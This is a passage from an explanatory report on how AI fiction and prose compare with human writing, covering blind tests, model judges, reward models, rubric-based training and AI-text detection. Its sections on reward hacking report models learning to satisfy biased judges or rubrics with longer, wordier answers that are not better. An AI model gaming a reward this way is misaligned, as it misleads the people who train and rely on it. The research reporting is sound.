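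People still guess whether AI made a work when it isn't labelled. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether AI or a human had made each of 50 pictures. People were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The data don't show whether they liked it because they thought a person made it, or the reverse. If the belief came first, some prejudice against AI remains in blind tests, especially among judges who know what AI work tends to look like.

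### Whether origin may count

Blind comparison is based on the assumption that only the work itself should matter. Haverals and Martin connect this view with literary theorists such as Roland Barthes, who argued in "The Death of the Author" that a text's meaning does not depend on its author. On this view, a reader who stops admiring a line after learning that a program wrote it is reacting to something other than the line itself.

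The opposing view is that a work is partly an achievement, and one cannot judge an achievement without knowing who did what. In 1937 the critic Abraham Bredius hailed a newly discovered painting as a masterpiece by Vermeer, but it was a recent forgery by Han van Meegeren, who confessed in 1945. The confession did not change the painting itself, but it showed that the work was less original, because it imitated a style three centuries old. Origin matters even more for a war memoir or a letter of condolence, because the reader wants to hear from someone who was there, or who cares. Reception theorists add that readers always interpret a text through their expectations, including their assumptions about its author.

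Blind tests are still a reasonable measure of ability, even though the second view convincingly explains why people value some works. If readers love a novel until they learn that a program wrote it, the program can evidently write novels that readers love. The book lacks a human author, which better software cannot supply. Blind results therefore bear more directly on the ten-year claim, while labelled results are better evidence of whether people will want work they know AI made.

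### Indistinguishable, preferred and successful

AI's work is indistinguishable from human work if judges can identify it no more often than they would by guessing. It is preferred if judges choose it more often than the human work. Work can meet either standard without meeting the other. A program that writes average student essays may be indistinguishable from a student, but judges may not prefer its essays. In the test that Chen and colleagues analysed, the median person identified 60% of the pictures correctly, which is better than guessing, yet the two pictures most often chosen as favourites were both made by AI.

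A blind preference test cannot predict success in a market, where buyers see prices, labels and famous names. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words at $81, while a writer in their study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human work of turning raw text into a readable book. Even so, a slightly worse book that costs so little to produce might sell well, and a better one might fail because readers buy authors they already know.

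### Automatic scores and model judges

Expert judges are expensive (Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for ten comparisons of quality), so researchers often use a formula or a language model instead. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, August 2026) tested both on 200 short stories, half by people and half by five recent models, and compared the results with ratings from 115 people.

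The formulas were nearly useless for predicting people's ratings. The Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text consists of phrases that do not already appear on the web, had a correlation of 0.07 with ratings of creativity. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, had weak negative correlations with almost everything people rated. Both formulas can give a phrase a high score because it is badly written.

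The model judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did little better. On the human-written stories, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People rated the human and AI stories about equally creative, but the model gave every AI story the highest score.

Some of this mismatch may come from the human ratings. Each story had only about two ratings, so the averages were noisy. Most of the raters were native Italian speakers, and many may have read the human stories in an AI translation. The judge model was also much weaker than the best models of 2026.

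Newer judges do much better on research ideas. *InsightPro* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's scores for 72 ideas correlated with experts' scores at 0.59, and the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. In *The Alien Space of Science*, a model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than the experts agreed with each other, although the test covered only ten pairs of reports. A judge does not need superhuman taste to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. In the earlier example, two people who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs, but a judge that always picked the better piece would agree with each of them on 70%.

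However, both studies compared AI work with other AI work, and a test of parity has to compare it with human work. *LitReview Arena* (2026) made that comparison for reviews of scientific literature. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but the model judge rated them so far below GPT-5.2's that it would almost never have chosen one. Not all model judges have this bias. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader for professional work that agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. The 13 model judges that Haverals and Martin tested chose AI passages 49.4% of the time without labels but only 29.8% of the time with correct labels, a bigger drop than among people.

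Creative quality still seems harder to judge than whether a writer followed instructions. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) compared a model judge with people on 30 pairs of texts. The model agreed with people 63% of the time about which text followed the instructions better, but only 40% of the time about which was better written. Since the judges could also declare a tie, 40% was barely better than chance.

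How well a model judge agrees with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan found that one judge's scores correlated at 0.55 with the experts' ratings of the news summaries and at 0.04 with the online workers' ratings. Making the judge 64 times larger greatly improved its agreement with the experts but not with the workers.

Researchers can reduce some errors by showing the judge each pair in both orders. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), even one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order changed. Using a panel of model judges helps less than one might expect, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. If they all overrate the same cliché, adding more judges doesn't correct the error.

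## How AI is trained on work that cannot be checked automatically

An automatic test lets a model practise quickly. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 competition maths problems. A program gave each solution the model wrote a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The model made about 61,000 attempts in roughly three hours on one machine, and its score on a standard test of such problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8%.

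Nobody can score short stories that quickly or cheaply. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid trained writers $7.50 per comparison. At that price, judging 61,000 stories would cost about $460,000. Training would also have to pause while people read the stories.

Mastroianni argues in Experimental History that measurement is a more basic problem than cost. He says people can hardly describe what is wrong with AI prose, let alone put a number on it, and "you can't minimize what you can't measure". More computing power would not help, because the training process would still have no way to determine which attempts were better. A breakthrough in "hardening the squishy problems", which means making them measurable, might prove him wrong.

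Mastroianni's account of how he acquired his taste suggests how AI might learn it. He spent his PhD proposing ideas to his adviser, who found the worst ones boring at once and the half-decent ones boring after a few hours. Eventually Mastroianni began to get bored before his adviser did. He insists that nobody could have put a number on the adviser's boredom, but he learned from it, so a person's reactions can teach taste even if nobody can explain them. Developers have tried several ways to collect enough of these reactions, or substitutes for them, to train AI.

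### Reward models

A reward model reads a request and a response and gives the response a score. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same request, with a record of which one a person chose. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes LitBench, a collection of 43,827 such pairs for creative writing. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

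loss = −ln[1/(1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))]

Here *r*₁ is the score of the response the person chose and *r*₂ is the score of the other. The part in square brackets is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the two scores as the strengths. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

The finished reward model then does the job of the automatic test. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training tries to increase

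reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how far the model's choice of words has moved from what it was before this training, and β sets the size of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because a reward model is less reliable on text unlike the examples it learned from.

Yin and colleagues also trained their small model this way, using 5,000 conversational requests. Its win rate on a test of open-ended conversation rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. Another language model judged the responses, so the figure may partly reflect the kinds of responses that language models tend to rate highly. Still, a reward model can evidently measure some kinds of quality well enough for training to improve them.

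### Flattery and other biases

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that this process suppresses good prose. Readers disagree about what good writing is, and developers train for the average user, so training favors a style that nobody minds over one that some people love and others hate. Many of the people who produce the training data earn a fixed fee per item, which gives them little reason to spend time on a rich or difficult answer.

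The data also records people's weaknesses. Someone who asks for an opinion on her poem may choose the reply that praises it, and a reward model trained on such choices will score praise highly. It may score long answers highly for a similar reason.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge model's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise largely cancels out over thousands of attempts because it favours no particular kind of writing, but bias does not. If the judge consistently favours longer drafts, the model learns to write them whether or not they are better, which researchers call reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, which found that training against a reward model beyond a certain point makes the results worse by a more trustworthy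 measure.

Some biases don't show up in a single comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* argues that AI overuses easy techniques that impress undemanding readers, such as the catchy contrast "It's not X — it's Y!" A person comparing two answers may see the technique only once and like it, and the reward model learns only from that first impression.

Reward models are also less reliable when the choice between responses is close. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 people to rate each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating less well when raters disagreed or when responses were about equally good. Taste is the ability to choose among competent options, so it is needed most here.

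### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of specific criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label each by importance. "Essential" criteria counted 1.0, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3, while avoiding a "pitfall" counted 0.9. A judge model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. For example, if a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets only the essential and important ones, the reward is 1.7/2.9, or 0.59. A checkable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, such as whether the final answer is 12.

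The judge can also read the whole rubric and give one overall mark. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on several versions of this reward, and the overall mark worked best when they tested the models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| What the judge used to give its mark in training | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| no rubric or model answer | 23.9% |
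| a model answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| a rubric that a language model wrote without seeing a model answer | 32.0% |
| a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| a rubric that a language model wrote after seeing a model answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped, especially when they drew on expert knowledge. A single generic rubric did worse because it missed what mattered for each question.

But a model can learn to satisfy the rubric without giving better answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the training judge's decisions against a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% later on. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave full credit to an answer that met only half of a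 two-part criterion.

Even a strong judge could not compensate for what the rubrics left out. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing every way an answer could mislead or bore a reader is much harder than listing the facts it should mention.

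This problem is probably worse for fiction, since a story can have vivid details and a surprising turn and still be dull. Sun (2026) is more hopeful in *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors*. She interviewed a paid writing evaluator who was told to measure tone by counting exclamation marks, and she points out that AI companies could ask better judges to write the rubrics. Literary agents, professors and trained writers have already produced 14 criteria for short stories, including whether each character is as complex as the story requires.

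Better criteria still need a judge that can apply them. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that ordinary judge models, and even automatically written rubrics, underrated expert human writing relative to fluent AI prose. Training on those judgements would teach a model to write worse, so the paper proposes training a reward model specifically to recognise expert writing.

### The gap between judging and producing

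Many people who could not write a good novel can tell which of two novels is better. Judging is easier because a reader only has to compare the stories in front of her, while a writer has to find a good story among a vast number of possible ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are also better at judging stories than writing them. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. If its picks were better on average than a single attempt, the model could recognise better work than it usually produced.

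The stories the model picked beat single attempts, even when it had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a bigger model. However, another language model, GPT-5.2, judged the stories, so this experiment did not show that people would agree.

Motwani and colleagues then used the gap for training:

1. The model writes eight stories for one prompt.
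2. A fixed copy of the original model compares each story with the other seven on a single criterion, such as whether the plot is coherent.
3. Each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins.
4. After every 100 rounds of training, a new criterion joins the list. It gets half the weight, and the earlier criteria share the rest.

Comparisons are useful because they still produce a winner when every story gets nine out of ten and scores can no longer distinguish between them. New criteria help protect against reward hacking. When the researchers trained models on one criterion alone, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 rounds and then fell.

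Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. In a separate test judged by GPT-5.2, the trained model beat the original 73.9% of the time, while a model trained with scores from a fixed rubric did so 57.5% of the time. Training with comparisons and a fixed rubric raised that to 69.6%, so comparisons accounted for most of the improvement in fiction. The full method also raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric.

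This is strong evidence against Mastroianni's claim that developers cannot train subjective skill. People noticed the improvement even though the researchers added no human ratings or help from a stronger model during training. But the result doesn't show that AI can match humans, because people were comparing the trained model with the same small model before training. Against an untrained model twice its size, the trained model won only 40% of the time, up from 12% before training.

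The method is also limited by what the judge can recognise. If a model cannot tell an honest sentence about grief from a glib one, comparing thousands of its own stories won't teach it the difference. Larger models may be able to improve more before they reach this limit. After training, the smallest model tested had a 54.6% win rate against its original version and the largest had a 75.2% win rate, but even the largest was small compared with leading models.

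Other researchers have tried to make the judge more informative. The judge in *Writing-Zero* (2025) writes its own principles of good writing before comparing two pieces. The one in *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) explains why one story is better, which gives more guidance than a score.

### Training on chosen authors

Fine-tuning a model on an author's books requires no judge, because developers can measure exactly how far the model's predictions differ from the author's actual words, even if nobody can say what makes the sentences good. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers preferred the AI excerpts only after the model had been fine-tuned this way.

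Mastroianni is therefore right that developers cannot directly minimise bad writing, but they can minimise the difference between a model's predictions and existing good writing. This works best where skilled people have left a large written record. It is less useful for an editor's judgement, much of which is expressed in deleted sentences and unrecorded conversations. Imitation also cannot show whether a departure from the author's style is an improvement or a mistake.

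### Sameness across models

Training for the highest reward can turn a slight preference into a rule. Suppose a model compares time to a river and to a thief equally often, and the reward model scores rivers 1 point higher. Under the formula with the penalty β, the best strategy multiplies the odds of a river by e^(1/β). The model should then choose rivers 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.3% of the time if β is 0.2. With no penalty, which is how Yin and colleagues ran their training, it should always choose rivers, even though many readers might prefer thieves.

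Jiang and colleagues looked for such repetition by collecting 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a social media motto, two models from the same company both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

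A reanalysis, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these figures exaggerate the problem. It found that two responses to the same request score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and format. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues studied scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses mentioned a river.

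Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses online but suspected that most of the responses they received came from AI. The evidence therefore shows that models repeat themselves and each other, but not how much less varied their responses are than those of a human population.

Changing the request can restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among responses whose main idea could be identified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

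Training methods can also preserve variety. Motwani and colleagues found that their model's word choices kept 93% of their original unpredictability after training with changing criteria, compared with 73% after training with a fixed rubric. However, less predictable word choices don't necessarily make writing more interesting.

### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

If practice at mathematics also made models better writers, developers could improve the models' fiction without having to judge it. Mastroianni argues that this can't happen, because no amount of objective intelligence can be converted into the subjective kind. He compares the hope that it can to Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players with enough of one resource can trade it for any other.

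Yin and colleagues found that some skill carries over between mathematics and conversation. Training on mathematics alone raised their model's win rate in open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%, about half the rate it reached when trained on conversational requests with a reward model. The original model had not been trained to answer requests, so part of the gain may come from learning to give complete, orderly answers. Training on more questions with known answers may not help much, since a similar model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. Training on conversation also raised the mathematics score to 79.2%, almost as high as training on mathematics did.

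A checkable task can also be closer to creative work than mathematics is. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models on a version of Codenames, in which one player gives a one-word clue linking several words on a board. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. A program can count how many of those words the other player guesses. The largest model improved modestly on eight of ten creativity tests, but the two smaller ones became better at reasoning and less creative.

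Habits that help models in mathematics do not automatically appear when they write. *R2-Write* (2026) examined the notes that models produce while working towards an answer. In mathematics, the models often checked their work and went back to try something else. When writing, they mostly planned and hardly ever checked or reconsidered, which may explain why this extra reasoning improved their writing only modestly.

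Developers' priorities also matter. When asked in January 2026 about the writing of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "just screwed that up", according to Futurism's *Regression to Mean*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering. Lambert thinks no company is ready to give up any ability in mathematics or coding for slightly better prose, because other abilities bring in more money.

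However, a model can train on both kinds of task without getting worse at either. When Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with conversational requests and used one reward model for both, the model kept its mathematics score and became much better at conversation. On this evidence, training on checkable tasks helps somewhat with subjective ones, but developers have to train on subjective tasks too to get most of the available improvement.

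### The supply of expert judgement

Expert opinions on short texts are affordable. At $7.50 per comparison, a dataset as large as LitBench would cost about $330,000, which is very little for a leading AI company. But someone who reads 250 words a minute needs more than 13 hours to compare two 100,000-word novels, so the same number of comparisons would take nearly 300 years of full-time reading. In research, experts may need years to find out which of two ideas was better.

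Old judgements also become less useful as models improve. A reward model trained on clumsy stories learns to penalise clumsiness, which helps little in choosing between two polished stories. Experts then have to judge the new stories, and they will probably disagree more often because the stories are closer in quality.

One way around the disagreement is to aim for one person's taste instead of the average. Sun wrote down her editing criteria and gave them to Claude, along with her past writing and goals. She found Claude, set up this way, as good as many human editors she had worked with. This is one writer's opinion of a tool she made for herself, but her method needed only one expert and no further training of the model.

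## Fiction and poetry compared with human writers

Researchers have compared AI fiction and poetry with human work many times, but the models, human writers, text lengths and readers usually differed between studies. A higher win rate could therefore mean better writing or an easier test.

### The first comparisons

The harshest result for language models came from *Art or Artifice?* (2024), a study led by Tuhin Chakrabarty that compared stories by three models with 12 from *The New Yorker*. The researchers wrote a short plot summary of each magazine story, and each model wrote a story of similar length from each summary. Ten experts in creative writing then judged all the stories on 14 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the ending felt earned. The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the criteria on average, while those by the two best models, GPT-4 and Claude, passed about 28% and 30%. The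 test was demanding because *The New Yorker* publishes a tiny share of submissions and edits what it accepts, whereas nobody selected or edited the models' stories.

Lay readers judging poems by a weaker model reached the opposite verdict in the same year. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 write poems in the styles of ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and T. S. Eliot. The readers then saw a mixture of these and the poets' own work, and guessed whether a person or a program had written each poem. They were right in 46.6% of 16,340 guesses, slightly below chance.

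In a second experiment, the researchers told a third of the participants that AI had written the poems, another third that people had, and the rest nothing. As Smithsonian Magazine reported, readers who thought the poems were by people gave higher ratings, regardless of who had written them. Readers who were told nothing rated the AI poems higher on average. This does not mean that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote better poetry than Eliot, because an Eliot poem is harder to follow on a first reading than a simple imitation of one.

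University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers found ChatGPT's stories nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. In another 2024 study, Nina Beguš of the University of California, Berkeley, compared stories by hundreds of people with stories by popular AI systems. She told The Independent that the AI stories were full of clichés and did not refer to any particular place or culture. The systems also kept producing the same story with slight changes, while the human stories varied widely.

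### A novelist's test, run twice

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a similar blind test in 2023 and again in August 2025, providing one of the few comparisons between two generations of models. In the first round, four published authors competed with ChatGPT 4 at flash fiction (stories of a few hundred words). Visitors to his blog, many of them writers, rated the pieces and guessed who had written them. They disagreed about the origin of most pieces, and two of the three they rated highest were by AI, though the third-placed piece only just beat the fourth. Lawrence (2025) recalled in *So ... is AI writing any good?* that he had found this "worrying".

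The second round used eight fantasy stories of about 350 words, four by AI and four by well-known authors, including Lawrence. The AI was ChatGPT 5, according to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported that the 964 voters preferred the AI stories this time and again could not reliably tell which stories were by AI.

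The change is consistent with ChatGPT having improved, but four stories on each side is a very small sample. The authors and the subject also differed, and a novelist who writes 200,000-word epics may not be at his best in 350 words.

### Imitating fifty authors

In the most careful comparison so far, by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the 28 trained writers competed with AI at imitating 50 celebrated authors. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all released in 2024. Humans imitated each author three times and each model did so once, which gave 150 pairs of excerpts to judge.

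The researchers also bought all the books by 30 living authors and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's work. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's words. They left the passage that the competitors would later write out of the training data. Each fine-tuned copy produced one excerpt, which the judges compared with the three human versions, making 90 pairs.

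In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), three trained writers judged each pair of human and AI excerpts, and the majority chose the winner. The human excerpt won 82.7% of the time against models that had only the written brief. After fine-tuning, the AI excerpt won 62% of the time.

Log-odds are a useful way to measure the size of this change. They are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so they are zero when the two sides are equal and negative when AI is behind. A majority of three cannot tie, so AI won the remaining 17.3% of the prompted comparisons:

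- with only the brief: ln(0.173/0.827) ≈ −1.56
- after fine-tuning: ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ +0.49

In the Bradley–Terry model, these figures measure the gap in strength between the two sides. AI went from 1.56 behind to 0.49 ahead, a gain of about 2.05, which multiplied its odds of winning by almost eight.

Majority voting makes both results look more decisive than the individual votes were. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimated that a single trained reader would choose the fine-tuned AI's excerpt 58% of the time, with a margin of error from about 52% to 63%. If three such readers vote independently, the majority chooses AI about 62% of the time (3 × 0.58² × 0.42 + 0.58³). The study's figures for prompted models imply that a single reader chose AI about 27% of the time. The log-odds of a single reader choosing AI therefore rose from about −1.0 with prompting to +0.3 with fine-tuning. This is still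 a reversal, but the trained readers' preference for the fine-tuned AI was mild.

General readers preferred the fine-tuned AI more strongly than the trained writers did, choosing its excerpt 70% of the time for quality. For faithfulness to the author's style, general readers chose it 80% of the time and trained writers 74%. The AI won more than half of the quality votes for 28 of the 30 authors, but this mostly reflects general readers' taste, because they cast seven-eighths of those votes. The AI did no better with authors who had published more, which suggests that even a fairly short list of books is enough for it to learn from.

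Each brief in the contest described a passage that the famous author had already written, so it did not test whether a model can think of something to write about. In the brief for Ottessa Moshfegh's excerpt, the narrator loses a friend in the attacks of 11 September 2001, watches the footage again and again, and feels a kind of awe at a woman leaping from the North Tower. Moshfegh came up with that image, which is the most memorable thing in the passage, and the competitors only had to put it into words.

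Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that finding the words is creative, because different writers turn the same events into quite different literature. That is true, and most readers would recognise Moshfegh by her sentences sooner than by her plots. But a novelist also has to invent the woman on the tower and know where she belongs in the book.

Imitation may also have put the human writers at a disadvantage. They had 20 sample passages and whatever they already knew of an author they had chosen, while the model was fine-tuned on everything the author had published. Their training had also prepared them to write in their own voices, which they weren't doing here. The judges never compared the AI's writing with Moshfegh's own writing, because they might have read the original or found it online.

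The trained judges' opinions were still hard to dismiss, since they also taught writing to undergraduates. When Chakrabarty interviewed 21 of them afterwards and told them which excerpts they had preferred, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

### Whole stories in 2026

In *Bot or not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete stories rather than excerpts. Each of 1,682 adults read one of six short stories. People wrote three of the stories, and ChatGPT wrote the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each reader that the author was a person or that it was AI, whether or not this was true.

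Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher than the human stories for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). Telling readers that a person had written a story raised its ratings by about 3%. The AI stories that readers believed to be human therefore scored highest, as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported. If the two effects simply add up, an AI story labeled as AI would still have scored slightly above a human story labeled as human.

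The experiment had many readers but only six stories. It shows that ChatGPT can write stories that ordinary readers like at least as much as some human ones, but not how its stories compare with human short stories in general, let alone with the best.

In two further experiments, about 900 people read one story of each kind and tried to say which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other, no better than guessing. People who said they knew a lot about AI did better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

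Weisberg thought readers liked the AI stories because they were clearer and easier to follow. The AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did. General readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study gave similar reasons, often praising an excerpt as "easier to follow".

Weisberg also argued that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing requires emotional understanding and lived experience. Her experiment is evidence against the strong view that readers will notice when an author has felt nothing. It is weaker evidence against Mastroianni's view, because he could say that he would expect a story to state its theme outright if its writer knows life only from reading.

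Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured variety as well as quality in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* They divided story writing into six stages, from a plan and a first draft to two rounds of review and revision. For some stories a different person did each stage, and for others AI did them all. Non-expert judges rated the all-AI stories as more creative, but all-AI stories written from the same prompt were more alike than the human ones. The human stories may have been rated less creative partly because six strangers took turns on each one, which is not how people normally write fiction.

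The researchers then put one person into an otherwise all-AI chain. When that person wrote the plan, the stories became more varied and stayed as creative as the all-AI ones, and the variety lasted through all the later AI stages. When the person made the revisions instead, the stories became more varied but less creative. So in this experiment the AI mainly lacked a range of starting ideas, and one person's plan was enough to supply it.

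### Better models or different tests

| Test | AI | Human side | Judges | Judges' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash fiction, 2023 | ChatGPT 4 | four published authors | blog readers | no clear winner |
| Short stories, 2024 | GPT-4, Claude and one other | *The New Yorker* | ten experts | human, by a wide margin |
| Poems, 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5 | ten famous poets | lay readers | AI |
| Flash fiction, 2025 | ChatGPT 5 | four well-known authors | blog readers | AI |
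| Imitations from a brief, 2025 | three models from 2024 | 28 trained writers | trained writers | human, by a wide margin |
| Same imitations | same | same | general readers | AI, slightly |
| Imitations after fine-tuning, 2025 | GPT-4o | 28 trained writers | trained writers | AI, slightly |
| Same imitations | same | same | general readers | AI, clearly |
| Short stories, 2026 | ChatGPT | three human-written stories | lay readers | AI |

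Lay readers' preferences show little sign of a trend, because they already favoured AI in 2024, when the model tested was ChatGPT 3.5. The result depended more on who was reading than on how new the model was. Lawrence's two rounds do suggest some progress, subject to the reservations above.

The expert results do not show steady progress either. Experts clearly preferred the human work in 2024, and again in 2025 when newer models were given only a brief. The two studies used different measures and different human writers, so the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. The one large change came from training rather than from a newer model. GPT-4o was among the models that lost heavily to the trained writers, but copies of it won after further training on particular authors. Only 30 of the 50 authors were in the second contest, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely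 to explain a swing this large.

A model's ordinary prose can therefore be a poor guide to what it is able to write, which matters for the ten-year claim. In 2025, developers were selling a model that professional writers thought wrote badly, but a median of $81 was enough to turn it into one whose excerpts they slightly preferred to their colleagues'. The obstacle in that case was how developers had trained the model to write, which they could have done differently.

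The tests also lag behind the technology, since the newest model named in any of them is ChatGPT 5, from August 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 may write better or worse than those in the table. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of the more than 86,000 readers who took a later quiz in *The New York Times* preferred the AI passages, but these readers chose to take part and judged only short passages.

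### How software recognises AI prose

Software can tell AI stories from human ones, even if readers cannot. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models could tell from a single document if a person or an AI had written it. The models could not search the web or see other samples of the author's work. Across more than 36,000 documents, including fiction, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI and misclassified one of 9,687 human texts. This ability is new. In a smaller sample, 55% of verdicts on prose by GPT-4o, from 2024, were correct, compared with 94% of those by Claude Fable 5.2.

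Memorised examples probably don't explain these results. Accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended. The models could also often identify which company's AI had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of stories and articles by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

AI and human writing also differ in their ideas, meaning the events, claims and organisation of a text. Desai and colleagues tested whether models could tell who had come up with a text's ideas, including in texts that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the AI's ideas in 98% of these, but other leading models did much worse, with Gemini 4 Argon at only 30%. If a strong enough reader can recognise an AI's plot after a person has rewritten every sentence, better prose alone will not make AI stories resemble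 human ones. This supports what Beguš found in 2024 and fits with the gain in variety that Li and colleagues got from human plans.

Being recognisable is not a fault in itself, though. Opus 5.5 could also name the author of 92% of stories by human writers it said it knew well, and nobody thinks less of a novelist for having a recognisable style. But a popular model's habits appear in the stories of everyone who uses it, not just in one novelist's dozen books.

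Fine-tuning can also remove the signs of AI writing. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models and only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. Trained writers tended to dislike the prompted models' excerpts that Pangram rated most likely to be AI-written, and clichés explained about a sixth of that link. With the fine-tuned models, the link largely disappeared. A newer detector might catch what that version of Pangram missed, but the trained writers' preferences also changed, so fine-tuning did more than evade detection.

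### Novels

Every comparison so far used texts that take a few minutes to read. In a novel, a detail from the second chapter may have to matter in the thirtieth, and a character has to change for reasons the reader comes to accept. Chakrabarty and colleagues thought that the models of 2025 could not yet do this on their own, but that it was "merely a matter of time" before models could.

People can already make books from AI text by planning the story, generating it in short pieces and editing the result. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention companies that help customers do this, and note that AI-generated books have found readers among self-published titles on Kindle. Those sales don't show that AI working alone can match human writers. A person may have supplied the plot and thrown away the bad chapters, and a book can sell because it is cheap or because readers of its genre finish several books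 a week.

A fair test would need many complete novels by AI and by professional authors, readers willing to finish them, and a record of how much human help each book had. Two or three books would be too few, for the same reason that six stories were. Until someone runs such a test, claims that AI has matched novelists, or is far from doing so, rest mostly on extrapolation from short texts.

### What gets past editors

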